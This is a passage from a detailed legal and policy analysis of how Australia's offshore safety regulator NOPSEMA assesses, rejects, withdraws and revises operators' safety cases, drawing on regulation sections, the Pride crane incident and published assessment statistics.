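Suppose the operator of the compressor platform plans carefully for leaking seals but never considers that the wind could carry gas into the air intake of the living quarters. The assessors miss this too, and NOPSEMA accepts the safety case. The operator follows its safety case throughout, but two years later gas enters the intake and explodes, killing three people.

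An operator that did what its safety case described has probably not breached section 2.45, even if the safety case turns out to have a gap. Section 2.44 is unlikely to apply either, because the regulations treat a safety case as in force once NOPSEMA has accepted it, and discovering a gap does not cancel the acceptance.

Section 2.46 is less clear. It prohibits work after a "significant new risk" arises, or an existing risk significantly increases, if neither the safety case nor a pending revision provides for it. But the intake had been in the same place since the platform opened, so the operator could argue that it had only discovered an existing risk. A prosecutor would have a stronger argument if the operator had later moved the intake closer to the compressor.

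The operator's main legal risk is under clause 9. A gas detector in the intake would have cost little, and a competent engineer should have thought of it, so the operator would struggle to show that it had taken all reasonably practicable steps. It could not escape this duty by pointing to NOPSEMA's acceptance, because of section 2.29. Employers, equipment suppliers and people in control of particular work have their own duties under the same schedule and might also be liable. Validators are not on NOPSEMA's list of these duty holders.

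If, however, nobody could reasonably have foreseen the hazard, the operator might have taken every reasonably practicable step. In that case, three people would have died without anyone breaking the law.

The safety regulations set no penalty for NOPSEMA if it accepts a deficient safety case. The agency would more likely have to answer to ministers or a public inquiry, as the Northern Territory's regulator did after Montara.

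A 2023 incident supports the view that acceptance does not protect an operator from enforcement. A crane wire failed on a support vessel off Western Australia, in what NOPSEMA called a dangerous near miss. The agency found that the operator, which had an accepted safety case, had not taken all reasonably practicable steps to keep people safe, and it gave notice that it intended to withdraw the acceptance.

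### Whether acceptance shifts responsibility to the regulator

Even with these rules, acceptance could in practice shift responsibility from the operator to NOPSEMA. An operator's managers may spend months answering an assessor's questions, then consider the matter closed once NOPSEMA accepts the safety case. Answers they give on time become part of the safety case, so NOPSEMA's concerns help shape the document it later accepts. Barrell blamed detailed rules for moving responsibility to the government, and requiring a regulator to accept each plan might have the same effect.

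The legal reply rests on section 2.29 and on who writes the safety case. NOPSEMA holds that the operator owns the document, and that those who create a risk must manage it because they know the installation best. The industry agrees, at least in principle. APPEA (now Australian Energy Producers) described the purpose of the safety case as making sure that duty holders are responsible for identifying and managing risks.

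This reply is convincing on legal liability but weaker on behaviour, because a manager who knows the company remains liable may still become less careful after a specialist regulator has found nothing wrong. NOPSEMA cannot easily prevent this, because examining a safety case more thoroughly makes it more reasonable for others to rely on its decision, while a cursory examination would make acceptance a weak safeguard.

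A regulator can also face public blame when the operator is legally responsible for safety. In December 2021 Shell's Prelude, a floating gas plant 475 kilometres off Western Australia, lost all power, and the supply remained unreliable for three days (NOPSEMA, *Direction*, 2021). The failures affected emergency response and safety-critical equipment (Oil & Gas Journal, *NOPSEMA grants approval for Shell Prelude FLNG restart*, 2022). NOPSEMA required Shell to fix the problem and show that the plant could safely recover essential power before production resumed (LNG Prime, *Shell's Prelude FLNG to remain offline after fire*). NOPSEMA later had to defend itself against claims that it had failed to investigate the incident properly (Energy News Bulletin, *NOPSEMA defends Shell Prelude oversight as transparency concerns grow*).

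## Time limits and requests for further information

An operator cannot start work until NOPSEMA accepts its safety case, so a slow assessment can leave a finished platform or a hired rig idle at great expense. The regulations give NOPSEMA 90 days to respond to a new safety case and 30 days for a revised one. NOPSEMA can meet these limits either by making a final decision or by telling the operator that it needs longer.

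### What NOPSEMA must do within the limit

Section 2.27 sets the 90-day limit, and section 2.35 sets the 30-day limit. Within the time limit, NOPSEMA must notify the operator in writing that it has accepted the safety case, rejected it, accepted it for some stages only, or accepted it with conditions or limitations. If it cannot decide in time, it must tell the operator and propose a timetable.

The regulations set no upper limit on that timetable, and neither section requires NOPSEMA to keep to it. The law requires NOPSEMA to give reasons for a decision but not for a delay. NOPSEMA's policy for its assessors, *Safety Case Assessment* (2025), requires them to give reasons for both.

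A decision NOPSEMA makes after the time limit is still valid. Without this rule, an operator might challenge a rejection, or a union might challenge an acceptance, because it arrived on day 91. The two sections set no penalty for lateness.

A safety case is not automatically accepted if NOPSEMA misses a time limit. If NOPSEMA has not replied by day 90, the operator of a new platform still cannot begin. The operator of an existing platform can continue under its old safety case but cannot make changes that the old one does not allow.

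This default protects workers when an operator wants to do something new, but less so when the revision is meant to fix a problem. Suppose an operator finds that its compressor leaks far more often than it had assumed, and submits a revised safety case with extra controls. Section 2.46 lets work continue while that revision is pending, so a slower assessment leaves the crew relying for longer on controls that NOPSEMA has not yet accepted.

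Both limits run from the day NOPSEMA receives the safety case, even if its staff start the assessment later. This could matter for a platform under construction overseas, if NOPSEMA waits to start the assessment until it and the operator agree on the scope of the validation. The regulations do not suspend the 90 days during that wait, so NOPSEMA would presumably have to send a delay notice.

NOPSEMA also sends a delay notice when an operator submits a second revision before NOPSEMA has decided on the first, because its policy is not to assess two at once. The policy commits NOPSEMA to giving a timetable for the second revision only "if possible", but the regulations require a timetable without that exception.

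A late validation can also hold up a decision. NOPSEMA's *Safety cases and validation*, a page of advice for operators, says that NOPSEMA can accept a safety case only if the validation arrives before the assessment period ends. The assessment policy allows more time, ordinarily 60 days after NOPSEMA has finished the rest of its assessment, and NOPSEMA may extend that if the operator has good reasons. If the assessors finish on day 85, the validation could arrive as late as day 145 without an extension.

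### Requests for further written information

During an assessment, NOPSEMA may ask the operator in writing for more information about any matter that a safety case must cover. The request must list each matter and give the operator at least 30 days to respond if the safety case is new, or at least 10 days if it is revised.

In a request for further information, assessors could ask the operator of the compressor platform why it expects only one serious leak every 100 years, because the formal safety assessment must cover the likelihood of each major accident event. They could not use the request to ask how much the operator expects to earn from the gas.

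On a strict reading, NOPSEMA's power to request information might not cover evidence that workers helped to write the safety case, because the operator must give NOPSEMA this evidence but does not necessarily have to include it in the safety case. In practice, the operator has a strong reason to answer such a request, because it must still satisfy NOPSEMA that workers helped.

If the operator provides everything NOPSEMA asked for within the time allowed, the information is treated as part of the original safety case. NOPSEMA must take it into account, and the operator must comply with it once the safety case is accepted. For example, if an operator says in its response that it will test the shutdown valves every month, it would breach its accepted safety case by testing them every three months.

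The regulations require only that the operator's answer be complete and on time. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024) refers to an operator that provides the information "satisfactorily", but the regulations do not use that word. A complete but unconvincing answer therefore becomes part of the safety case and may give NOPSEMA a reason to reject the case.

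### Late and partial answers

The regulations do not specify what happens to a late or incomplete answer. Suppose NOPSEMA asks the compressor operator three questions, about the leak estimate, the valve tests and the maintenance crew's training, and gives it 30 days to respond. The operator answers the first two on day 25 and the third on day 37.

On a literal reading, section 2.25 gives none of the three answers automatic effect, not even the two that were on time, because it applies only if the operator provides "all information requested" within the period. NOPSEMA may still read all three, but the section does not oblige it to.

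NOPSEMA warns in its guidance that, if the information does not arrive in time, it will generally decide based on what it already has. That would probably include the first two answers. It is less clear whether NOPSEMA would consider the third if it arrived late but before the decision.

Another difficulty is that an operator may not be legally bound by promises in a late answer if that answer is not part of the safety case. This matters if NOPSEMA wants to accept the safety case because of something in the answer. NOPSEMA can avoid the problem by asking for an updated safety case that includes the new material, which its guidance already allows. It can also let the operator resubmit, in which case NOPSEMA (2026) asks the operator to incorporate its earlier answers and supply a copy with every change marked.

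The rule for design notifications is more lenient. NOPSEMA must still specify a period of at least 30 days, but the information becomes part of the notification once the person has provided all of it, even if the period has ended.

### Whether a request stops the clock

For a design notification, a request for further information does pause the time limit. Section 2.4J excludes the days from the request to the arrival of the last piece of information, inclusive. If NOPSEMA makes a request on day 40 and receives the last piece on day 75, 36 days do not count, and the limit moves from day 90 to day 126. NOPSEMA's *Design Notification Scheme Assessment* (2025) allows discussion before and after the reply, but treats information as part of the notification only if it arrives in writing.

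NOPSEMA also pauses its assessments of environment plans. Sharma reported in *Oz Seeks Information on Equinor's Bight Drilling Plans* that NOPSEMA gave the Norwegian company Equinor 60 days to answer a request for information about exploration drilling, and suspended the assessment until Equinor replied.

The sections on safety cases have no provision for pausing the time limit, so the 90 or 30 days appear to keep running while the operator prepares its answer. Another part of the regulations does provide for a pause, which suggests that the government meant the two to work differently.

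That argument is not conclusive. The design notification rule was new in 2024, while the government largely copied the safety case sections from the 2009 regulations, so the drafters may have kept the old wording. But NOPSEMA's documents fit the natural reading. The guidance warns that requests can take an assessment beyond the normal period, and the policy limits how many requests assessors may make. NOPSEMA would have less need for that limit if the waiting time did not count towards the period.

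The policy normally allows two requests for further information on a new safety case and one on a revised safety case. If a new safety case would need a third request, NOPSEMA concludes that the operator cannot provide the information, and should generally reject the case. Assessors may make an extra request in exceptional circumstances, such as when the operator misunderstood the question or a minor clarification would probably settle the matter, but they must record their reasons.

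### The timelines, worked through

Suppose NOPSEMA receives a new safety case for the compressor platform on day 0 and gives the operator the minimum 30 days to answer a request for further information. If it sends the request on day 60, the answer is due on day 90, the same day NOPSEMA must respond to the safety case. For a revised safety case, with 10 days to answer, the equivalent date is day 20. These are the latest dates that fit within the limits, but they leave NOPSEMA no time to read the answer, so in practice it has to send requests earlier.

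| Step (illustrative) | New safety case | Revised safety case |
|---|---|---|
| NOPSEMA receives the safety case | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| NOPSEMA sends one request | Day 40 | Day 12 |
| The operator's answer is due | Day 70 | Day 22 |
| Time left to read the answer and decide | 20 days | 8 days |
| NOPSEMA must respond | Day 90 | Day 30 |

If NOPSEMA requests further information twice about a new safety case, the operator's answers can take up 60 of the 90 days. That leaves the assessors 30 days. They might spend 15 reading the whole safety case and writing their first questions, seven studying the first answers and writing more questions, and eight studying the second answers and deciding. An operator that answers quickly gives them more time. Otherwise they may well have to send a delay notice, even if nobody has been slow.

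The time limit restarts if NOPSEMA proposes to reject the safety case and the operator uses its right to change and resubmit it. For example, if NOPSEMA proposes rejection on day 90 and the operator takes 60 days to make changes and resubmit, NOPSEMA has until day 240 to respond. The process can therefore take eight months without NOPSEMA missing a deadline. For a revised safety case, the same sequence takes up to 90 days if the operator spends 30 days on its changes.

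The regulations do not list a proposal to reject a safety case among the notices that satisfy the time limit. In its guidance, NOPSEMA appears to count such a proposal, which offers the operator a chance to resubmit, as one of them. That reading is sensible because NOPSEMA must make the offer before it can reject the safety case. But it means that NOPSEMA can meet the time limit without accepting the safety case, by rejecting it, inviting a new version or announcing a delay.

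### How often NOPSEMA responds on time

In the year to June 2025, NOPSEMA gave notice on 203 major documents and met the legal time limits for 97 per cent of them, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). It attributed the late notices to extenuating circumstances, which it had discussed with the companies when they submitted the documents.

That leaves about six late notices. The 203 documents include plans for wells and for protecting the environment, so the figure does not directly measure performance on safety cases. But NOPSEMA gives notice on about 100 safety cases a year, so even if all six late notices concerned safety cases, it would have been on time for roughly 94 per cent of them.

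NOPSEMA's *Charts* show on-time notices for each year from 2016 to 2025, grouping safety cases with diving documents and pipeline safety plans. They count the first formal notice to the company, so a letter on day 89 announcing a delay would seem to count as on time, however long the final decision takes. The charts also leave out assessments still in progress, so a very slow one does not affect the figures until it ends, and never affects them if the company recalls its submission.

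NOPSEMA's annual data tables show how far the first notice can differ from the end of the assessment. These are the totals for new and revised safety cases together:

| Year | Submitted | First notice given | Assessment completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| 2018 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| 2019 | 74 | 72 | 72 |
| 2020 | 79 | 75 | 78 |
| 2021 | 68 | 68 | 67 |
| 2022 | 99 | 101 | 78 |
| 2023 | 98 | 93 | 114 |
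| 2024 | 97 | 96 | 91 |
| 2025 | 109 | 110 | 108 |

In 2022 NOPSEMA gave operators a first formal notice on 101 safety cases but completed only 78, so at least 23 of the 101 had no final outcome by the end of that year. Revisions account for the whole gap, with 92 first notices and 68 completions. In 2023 NOPSEMA completed 114 safety cases, more than it received, and largely cleared the backlog.

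Operators submitted 21 more safety cases in 2022 than NOPSEMA finished assessing. Some operators may have withdrawn theirs, but at the 2023 rate of about two completions a week, 21 safety cases are nearly ten weeks' work. A count of first notices would not show this backlog, because NOPSEMA gave slightly more first notices in 2022 than it received safety cases.

In the other years the totals are close, and over the whole period NOPSEMA received 824 submissions and completed 809 assessments. NOPSEMA therefore keeps up with its work over time, but the totals do not show how long each operator waited. The yearly figures could match equally well whether every assessment took six weeks or six months. The tables omit the length of assessments and the number of requests for information, the two figures an operator would most want when planning a project.

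### Complaints about delay

The loudest complaints about NOPSEMA's speed concern environment plans. Thomas reported in *Offshore approval wait times reach 562 days* that the industry had called on the government to fix a "broken" system. Environment plans for exploration were taking 562 days on average and those for development 400, up from about 180 before a Federal Court ruling created uncertainty about the rules. NOPSEMA (2024) later told the Senate that an assessment still took 12 to 13 months on average.

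These figures show that a legal time limit may be a poor guide to the total wait, though they do not show that safety cases are slow. NOPSEMA's 2026 guideline gives the period for an environment plan as 30 days, the same as for a revised safety case. Environment plans are also among the documents counted in the 97 per cent on-time figure for 2024–25, a year that began less than a month after NOPSEMA gave the Senate that average.

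The industry has complained less about how long NOPSEMA takes to assess safety cases. APPEA (2015) told a government review that assessment times were within the set limits. It asked for more consistency between inspectors, and warned of diminishing returns from exhaustive demonstrations that risk is ALARP. That warning also applies to requests for information, because each extra question about a remote risk takes the operator time to answer and may change nothing on the platform.

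Some of the delay in any approval comes from the company. In March 2017, Energy News Bulletin's *NOPSEMA* page carried the headline "NOPSEMA delays overstated". According to the summary below it, approvals spent half as much time with companies as with regulators, which would make the companies' share a third of the total. The summary did not separate safety cases from other approvals.

NOPSEMA attributes delays in assessing safety cases to poor submissions. Its policy is to treat a failure to reach acceptance as a sign of a poor safety case unless there is some other reason, so it prefers to refuse a case within the time limit rather than ask further questions. This is somewhat reasonable, since an operator that knows its platform should be able to explain it in two rounds of questions.

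But the presumption also suits NOPSEMA, because a prompt refusal counts as giving notice on time. If an operator has one small gap left on day 85, a third request might resolve it in a few weeks, while resubmission gives NOPSEMA up to another 90 days. The exception for minor clarifications should cover that operator, if the assessors are willing to use it. NOPSEMA's own procedures also cause delays unrelated to the quality of the safety case, such as when a second revision has to wait for the first. Without published figures on how long assessments take and how many requests NOPSEMA makes, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay is due to weak safety cases and how much to a busy regulator.

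## Rejection, resubmission and withdrawal

Before NOPSEMA rejects a safety case, it must tell the operator that it proposes to do so and give the operator a reasonable opportunity to change and resubmit the document. If the second version also fails, NOPSEMA must reject it. NOPSEMA can also withdraw an acceptance, but only on certain grounds and after at least 30 days' notice.

From 2021 to 2025, about one assessment in six ended without acceptance. Since 2017 NOPSEMA has recorded only three notices that it intended to withdraw an acceptance.

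### The second chance

Section 2.26 of the regulations sets out the procedure for new safety cases, and section 2.34 repeats it for revised ones. Suppose NOPSEMA finds that the operator of the compressor platform has not justified its estimate of one serious leak every 100 years, and proposes to reject the safety case. The operator may resubmit it with any changes it considers necessary. It could collect leak records from similar compressors, or resubmit the same estimate without new evidence. If NOPSEMA is still not satisfied, it must reject the safety case.

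The operator can then submit a new safety case, because the regulations do not limit the number of submissions. NOPSEMA's assessment policy mentions repeated rejections.

The regulations do not define a "reasonable opportunity" or set a period for it. They require NOPSEMA to give reasons for its final decision but do not mention reasons for the proposal. In practice NOPSEMA has to explain the problem, since an operator has no reasonable chance of fixing a fault it has not been told about.

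It is less clear what happens if the assessors find a fault in the second version that they missed in the first. Suppose the operator fixes its leak estimate, but an assessor now notices that the life rafts hold too few people. On a literal reading, NOPSEMA must reject the safety case, because the operator has had its opportunity to change the document. The operator could reply that this opportunity was not reasonable, since nobody had mentioned the life rafts. NOPSEMA could probably avoid the dispute by requesting further information about the rafts.

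The regulations also do not say what happens if the operator never resubmits. The duty to reject arises only once "the operator resubmits the safety case", so NOPSEMA may never formally reject a safety case that the operator abandons after the first refusal.

### What a rejection does to the facility

At a new facility, a rejection stops the project until a later version succeeds.

An existing facility can usually keep running if NOPSEMA does not accept a revised safety case. Under section 2.36, the previous safety case remains in force as if the operator had never submitted the revision. For example, an operator that wanted to add a second compressor could not add it, but could go on producing gas with the first.

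This also applies to the revision that every operator must submit every five years. An accepted safety case has no expiry date, so if NOPSEMA rejects the revision, the platform can keep operating under a safety case that is more than five years old.

A rejection is more serious when the revision deals with a risk that has grown, such as a compressor that leaks more often than the operator assumed. Section 2.46 protects the operator only while the revision is pending. Once NOPSEMA rejects the revision, the operator may be committing an offence by keeping the compressor running, even though its old safety case is still in force.

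### Withdrawing an acceptance

NOPSEMA can also withdraw its acceptance of the old safety case if it has rejected a revision. The other grounds for withdrawal in section 2.37 are that the operator failed to revise its safety case when required, disobeyed an inspector's notice, or breached Schedule 3 to the offshore petroleum Act. The last ground is very broad because Schedule 3 contains the operator's general safety duty.

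The grounds for withdrawal do not include a mistake by NOPSEMA. If its staff realise that they should never have accepted a safety case, and the operator has broken no rule, NOPSEMA cannot cancel the acceptance outright. It would have to request a revision, and could withdraw the acceptance if the operator did not submit one or if NOPSEMA rejected the revision.

Before withdrawing an acceptance, NOPSEMA must give the operator at least 30 days' written notice with its reasons, and set a date for written submissions. It may send copies of the notice to others, such as the company that owns the gas, and they may make submissions too. NOPSEMA must consider the submissions and anything the operator has done to fix the problem or prevent a recurrence, so an operator can try to keep its acceptance by making repairs during the notice period.

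This process is too slow for an emergency. An inspector who finds an immediate threat to someone's safety can issue a prohibition notice, which stops the activity at once.

Withdrawal is also awkward for a crewed platform. Without a safety case in force, the ban on unauthorised work covers maintenance and decommissioning as well as production, but someone still has to keep the gas contained. NOPSEMA can ease this problem by setting a later date for the withdrawal to take effect, which gives the operator time to shut down safely. Withdrawal is easier for a vessel, which can stop work and leave.

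The safety regulations provide no appeal against a rejection or a withdrawal, although the Act provides a review of decisions by individual inspectors. According to the notes on NOPSEMA's *OHS Improvement Notice* (2023), an operator, an affected employer or a health and safety representative can ask a reviewing authority to reconsider an improvement notice. An operator can therefore seek a review of an order to repair a crane, but has no equivalent route when NOPSEMA takes away its permission to operate. It could still go to court, where judges would normally decide whether NOPSEMA had followed the law and would not reassess its engineering judgement.

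### The crane wire on the *Pride*

The best-documented notice of intention to withdraw an acceptance concerns the *Pride*, an offshore support vessel working for Chevron on the Gorgon gas project off Western Australia. Its crew was doing light well intervention, which is work on an existing seabed well from a vessel instead of a drilling rig. On 19 September 2023 the main crane's wire broke. A 40-tonne module fell 17 metres to the seabed, followed by about 1,300 metres of wire and the control cable clamped to it, according to NOPSEMA's *The Regulator* (2024). Offshore Energy's *Subsea module sinks to seabed off Australia due to crane incident* reports that the contractor, Expro, said the module had been about 15 metres above the seabed.

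Nobody was hurt, and the falling equipment missed the wells. A NOPSEMA director called them some of the most prolific gas wells in the world, and said hitting them could have had a very different outcome.

The crane had been winding its wire in and out to cancel the movement of the waves. It did this at similar depths for months, so the same short section kept bending over the pulleys until it wore out. Better inspections could have caught the wear. In its notice to the vessel's owner, FTAI, NOPSEMA described an inspection in January 2023 in which the crew had not measured the wire's diameter or cleaned off the grease, which hid any broken strands or corrosion. They had also not properly examined the wire at around 1,300 metres, the part most likely to have been damaged when a pulley bearing failed in October 2022.

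The written maintenance system called for greasing the whole working length of the wire, with some to spare, but in April 2023 the crew greased only the first 900 metres. The system also specified magnetic testing, which finds hidden damage without harming the wire, but the operator tested cut-off samples to destruction instead. An assessor would have had little reason to object to the written instructions, because the failure was in how the crew carried them out.

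On 19 April 2023, five months before the wire broke, a NOPSEMA inspector issued an *OHS Improvement Notice* (2023) about the vessel to its operator, V.Ships. The later notice to FTAI cites it as evidence that V.Ships had failed to inspect, audit or maintain safety-critical equipment.

On 30 November 2023, 72 days after the wire broke, NOPSEMA notified V.Ships that it intended to withdraw its acceptance of the *Pride*'s safety case. It acted under the 2009 regulations then in force.

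NOPSEMA also issued improvement notices to Expro, the main contractor, and to FTAI, and required Chevron to work out why its own checks had missed the problem. FTAI had 90 days to find the root cause, bring in outside experts to audit the crane's maintenance, and complete outstanding repairs. The version of NOPSEMA's *Published directions and notices* that runs to July 2024 lists Expro's notice as complied with and FTAI's as still open, about four months after its deadline.

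NOPSEMA partly blamed the contracts between the four companies. V.Ships was the operator and had the legal duty to keep the crane safe, but it was in effect a subcontractor with limited control over the work. For example, crew members had been asking FTAI when and where to grease the wire.

It is unclear whether NOPSEMA later withdrew the acceptance. Energy News Bulletin's *NOPSEMA dishes out multiple sanctions over wire snap incident at Gorgon* reported that the regulator had "stripped" the operator of it. But when NOPSEMA described the case in its magazine in September 2024, ten months after the notice, it mentioned only the intention to withdraw. NOPSEMA's *Annual Report 2023–2024* also mentions only the intention, though it calls the notice one of the agency's strongest enforcement actions. NOPSEMA was keen to publicise the case and would probably have mentioned a completed withdrawal,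 so the newspaper may have misread the notice. NOPSEMA may not have withdrawn the acceptance because V.Ships fixed the problem or the vessel left.

NOPSEMA issued the other two notices of intention between 2017 and 2022, but its data tables do not name the operators. The tables record one notice in 2024 and none in 2023, although the *Pride* notice is dated November 2023. The annual report counts only one notice in the year to June 2024, so NOPSEMA probably entered the *Pride* notice under the wrong calendar year. The tables do not include completed withdrawals, so they do not show whether any of the three operators lost its acceptance.

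### How often safety cases fail

NOPSEMA publishes how many assessments it completes each year and how many safety cases it accepts. The difference gives a first estimate of how often safety cases fail assessment.

| Year | Assessments completed | Safety cases accepted | Difference | Share of completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 67 | 56 | 11 | 16% |
| 2022 | 78 | 62 | 16 | 21% |
| 2023 | 114 | 95 | 19 | 17% |
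| 2024 | 91 | 73 | 18 | 20% |
| 2025 | 108 | 93 | 15 | 14% |
| Total | 458 | 379 | 79 | 17% |

NOPSEMA's *Quarterly Tables 2025* shows that it accepted 86 per cent of 14 new safety cases and 82 per cent of 99 revised ones, or 93 accepted and 20 not accepted. The annual figures also show 93 acceptances, but the quarterly table has five more completed assessments, all of them revisions. The share not accepted in 2025 is therefore 14 per cent on the annual figures and 18 per cent on the quarterly ones. Both sets of tables show the same number of submissions. The quarterly table may count some resubmitted safety cases twice, but NOPSEMA does not explain the difference.

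The rate varies a lot within a year. NOPSEMA did not accept 15 of the 60 safety cases it finished assessing in the first half of 2025, but only 5 of 53 in the second half. In the first nine months of 2024, the figure was 7 of 57, according to NOPSEMA's *Quarterly Data Tables* for that period. The early 2026 edition implies 2 of 16. With numbers this small, a few weak submissions from one operator could shift the rate considerably, so the five-year figure is more reliable than any single quarter's.

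NOPSEMA also publishes a chart of submissions it has not accepted since 2016. The chart groups safety cases with diving safety systems, as its on-time charts do. This probably makes little difference, since NOPSEMA completed only two assessments of diving safety systems in 2025.

It would still be wrong to call 17 per cent the rejection rate. "Not accepted" covers several outcomes, including "rejected" and "refused to accept", and NOPSEMA does not state whether it includes a first refusal that the operator can answer by resubmitting. The published totals for 2025 are therefore consistent with very different results. If the 20 safety cases not accepted were all first refusals, and operators resubmitted them all successfully within the year, the 113 completed assessments covered only 93 different safety cases, and NOPSEMA eventually accepted every one. If all 20 were final rejections, nearly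 one safety case in five failed for good.

An operator that expects a refusal could also withdraw its safety case, and the tables would then show no refusal. The small gap between submissions and completed assessments since 2017 suggests that operators don't do this often.

### Why they fail

The public does not normally see NOPSEMA's reasons for a rejection. The agency publishes directions, improvement notices and prohibition notices within 21 days, but according to its website this rule does not cover other notices or letters, which excludes rejections and notices of intention to withdraw an acceptance. The details of the *Pride* case are public mainly because NOPSEMA also issued improvement notices and wrote about the incident in its magazine.

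NOPSEMA's *Vessel facilities subject to external hydrocarbon hazards* warns that the agency can decide whether a safety case is appropriate only if it contains enough detail. The safety case must also stand alone, so an operator must describe what its maintenance manual provides, for example, rather than just cite it. Missing detail and reliance on outside documents are therefore likely reasons for refusal, though the guidance does not show how common they are.

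NOPSEMA could publish more about safety cases without naming anyone. Its 2025 performance report lists common faults in offshore project proposals (the early environmental plans for whole projects), such as environmental targets that nobody can measure. For safety cases, it gives only counts and trends.

### A real power or a round of negotiation?

The failure rate is good evidence that NOPSEMA uses its power to refuse. Every year from 2021 to 2025, between 14 and 21 per cent of assessments ended without acceptance, and in 2025 the rate was similar for new and revised safety cases. Under the very different system that applied to Montara, a Northern Territory official approved the well caps within 30 minutes. A refusal also costs the operator money if it keeps a platform or rig idle for longer.

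A sceptic could reply that the second chance makes refusal a stage of negotiation. Since NOPSEMA prefers a refusal to a further round of questions, "not accepted" may often mean little more than "answer these points and try again". The figures for environment plans fit this explanation. In 2025 NOPSEMA accepted all 30 of the environment plans it finished assessing, but those assessments have tended to take many months. An operator with a weak environment plan may face a long series of questions, while one with a weak safety case gets a quick refusal and a second attempt, but both may end up with an accepted document.

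The sceptic can also point out that most refusals do not interrupt existing work. About 18 of the 20 safety cases not accepted in 2025 were revisions, so the facilities generally still had an earlier safety case in force. If NOPSEMA finally rejected any of those revisions, it had a ground to withdraw the earlier acceptance, but it issued no notice that year that it intended to do so.

This last point is weaker than it looks. If an operator asks to add a compressor and fails to show that it can do so safely, it is sensible to refuse the compressor and let the rest of the platform keep operating. A revised safety case may also cover a new drilling campaign, and refusing it would then prevent work that the operator badly wants to begin. Withdrawals may be rare because the penalty is so severe that operators avoid giving NOPSEMA cause, but they would also be rare if nobody believed that NOPSEMA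 would withdraw an acceptance.

NOPSEMA's published figures show that it often refuses safety cases, but there is little sign that it often stops an operator for good. A refusal can still improve safety. If the compressor operator installs a second type of gas detector to get its safety case accepted, the crew is safer, even if NOPSEMA always expected to accept the second version. If the operator only rewrites a few paragraphs about the detectors it already has, the refusal has achieved much less. The final acceptance rate would be the same in both cases.

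To show whether refusal changes what operators do, NOPSEMA would first have to track each refused safety case and publish how many operators resubmitted, succeeded, failed again or gave up. An independent reviewer would then need to compare the first and second versions, which should be feasible because NOPSEMA already asks operators to mark every change when they resubmit. If operators mostly changed equipment, staffing or maintenance, or dropped plans they could not justify, refusal would be a real constraint. Refusal would do little to constrain them if they mostly changed the wording and nearly every safety case passed on the second attempt.

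## Keeping an accepted safety case true to the facility

A facility keeps changing after NOPSEMA accepts its safety case. Steel corrodes, contractors come and go, and operators add equipment. The operator must submit a revised safety case after certain changes, whenever NOPSEMA requests one, and every five years. Between revisions, NOPSEMA's inspectors check whether the operator is doing what it promised in the safety case.

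Revisions far outnumber new safety cases, by 96 to 13 in 2025. NOPSEMA does not publish how many revisions came from each trigger, but the five-yearly reviews probably account for only a minority. If each of the 169 facilities had its own safety case, about 34 reviews would fall due in an average year. The actual number is lower because one safety case can cover several facilities.

### Changes that require a revision

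Section 2.30 of the regulations lists the changes after which an operator must submit a revised safety case "as soon as practicable". The examples below come from NOPSEMA's guidance.

| Trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical knowledge behind the safety case is out of date, so the safety case is no longer adequate | Pipes across the industry leak more often than the operator assumed |
| A planned modification or decommissioning that the safety case does not adequately cover | The operator wants to alter the processing plant to raise production |
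| A series of planned modifications that together significantly change the risk of major accidents | The operator's list of small changes shows that the facility no longer matches its description |
| A significant change to the safety management system | A reorganisation affects the people who run critical controls |
| A different mixture in a pipeline | The operator wants to carry a gas that the safety case does not mention |
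| New activities | The operator has finished installing a platform and wants to start production |
| Loss or removal of a control measure critical to safety | The operator permanently disables an unreliable shut-off valve on the seabed |
| A significant rise in risk to people, in one step or several | A disease-carrying pest arrives at the facility |

Smaller changes go through the operator's own procedure for managing change. An operator can turn a little-used storeroom into a gym, or replace a fire pump with an identical one, without submitting anything to NOPSEMA. But a replacement that looks identical may not be. NOPSEMA's guidance describes a crane whose hoist was fitted with a motor of the wrong size, which looked very similar to the right one and went in the same place. A week later the motor failed while the crew was lowering a 50-tonne load, and a piece that broke off killed a worker.

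The regulations do not define "significant". NOPSEMA suggests that a change is significant if it alters the basis on which NOPSEMA accepted the safety case, and leaves the operator to decide whether a change meets that test. The decision is hardest when changes are gradual. Suppose the operator of the compressor platform makes five modifications, each raising the risk of a major accident by 4 per cent. None looks significant alone, but together they raise the risk by about 22 per cent. The operator will notice this only if it tracks the cumulative increase.

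The trigger for a series of modifications covers only changes that the operator proposes. Corrosion can raise the risk just as much, and it falls under the last trigger in the table, which applies whatever the cause.

Section 2.30(5) has a small drafting flaw. It lets an operator, with NOPSEMA's agreement, revise only part of its safety case for revisions under "subsection (1) or (2)". But subsection (2) contains only exceptions, and the requirement to revise when risk rises is in subsection (3). Read literally, an operator dealing with one growing risk must resubmit the whole safety case. The drafters probably meant to refer to subsection (3).

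NOPSEMA calls the safety case a "living" document and encourages operators to keep improving it between formal revisions, but operators must follow the version NOPSEMA accepted. An operator that starts using a better way to test its shutdown valves may be working contrary to its accepted safety case, which is an offence even if the new method is safer. NOPSEMA can consent to a departure, but its policy is to do so only in extraordinary circumstances, and not when the operator could have planned ahead. To avoid this problem, NOPSEMA advises operators to define in the safety case which changes they may make on their own.

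### Requests from NOPSEMA and the five-year review

NOPSEMA can also request a revision under section 2.31, usually because an inspection or investigation has exposed a weakness in the safety case. The request must state what the revision must cover, the deadline and the grounds. The operator has 21 days to object. If NOPSEMA rejects the objection, it must give reasons, and the operator must then comply.

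NOPSEMA rarely uses this power. It recorded 11 requests from 2016 to 2025, while operators submitted 759 revisions. The system therefore depends heavily on operators noticing for themselves when their safety cases are out of date.

The five-year review is a check on operators that fail to notice their safety case no longer matches the facility. Under section 2.32, the operator must submit a revision in the last 14 days of each five-year period, even if it revised the safety case for another reason a month earlier. It must explain how it will keep its controls working, and NOPSEMA also expects it to compare its original assumptions with what happened. After five years, the compressor operator would have test records for its shutdown valves, but one platform's history would provide little evidence about whether leaks are as rare as it assumed.

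The regulations and NOPSEMA's guidance seem to count the five-year periods after the first one differently. If NOPSEMA accepted a safety case on 1 July 2025, the regulations require revisions in late June 2030 and late June 2035. The guidance describes the second deadline as five years after NOPSEMA accepts the first five-yearly revision. If NOPSEMA accepted that revision in October 2030, the next would be due in October 2035, so an operator that followed the guidance could miss the legal date by several months. The maximum penalty for missing that date is half the penalty for ignoring a trigger in section 2.30 or a request from NOPSEMA.

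### Losing a critical control

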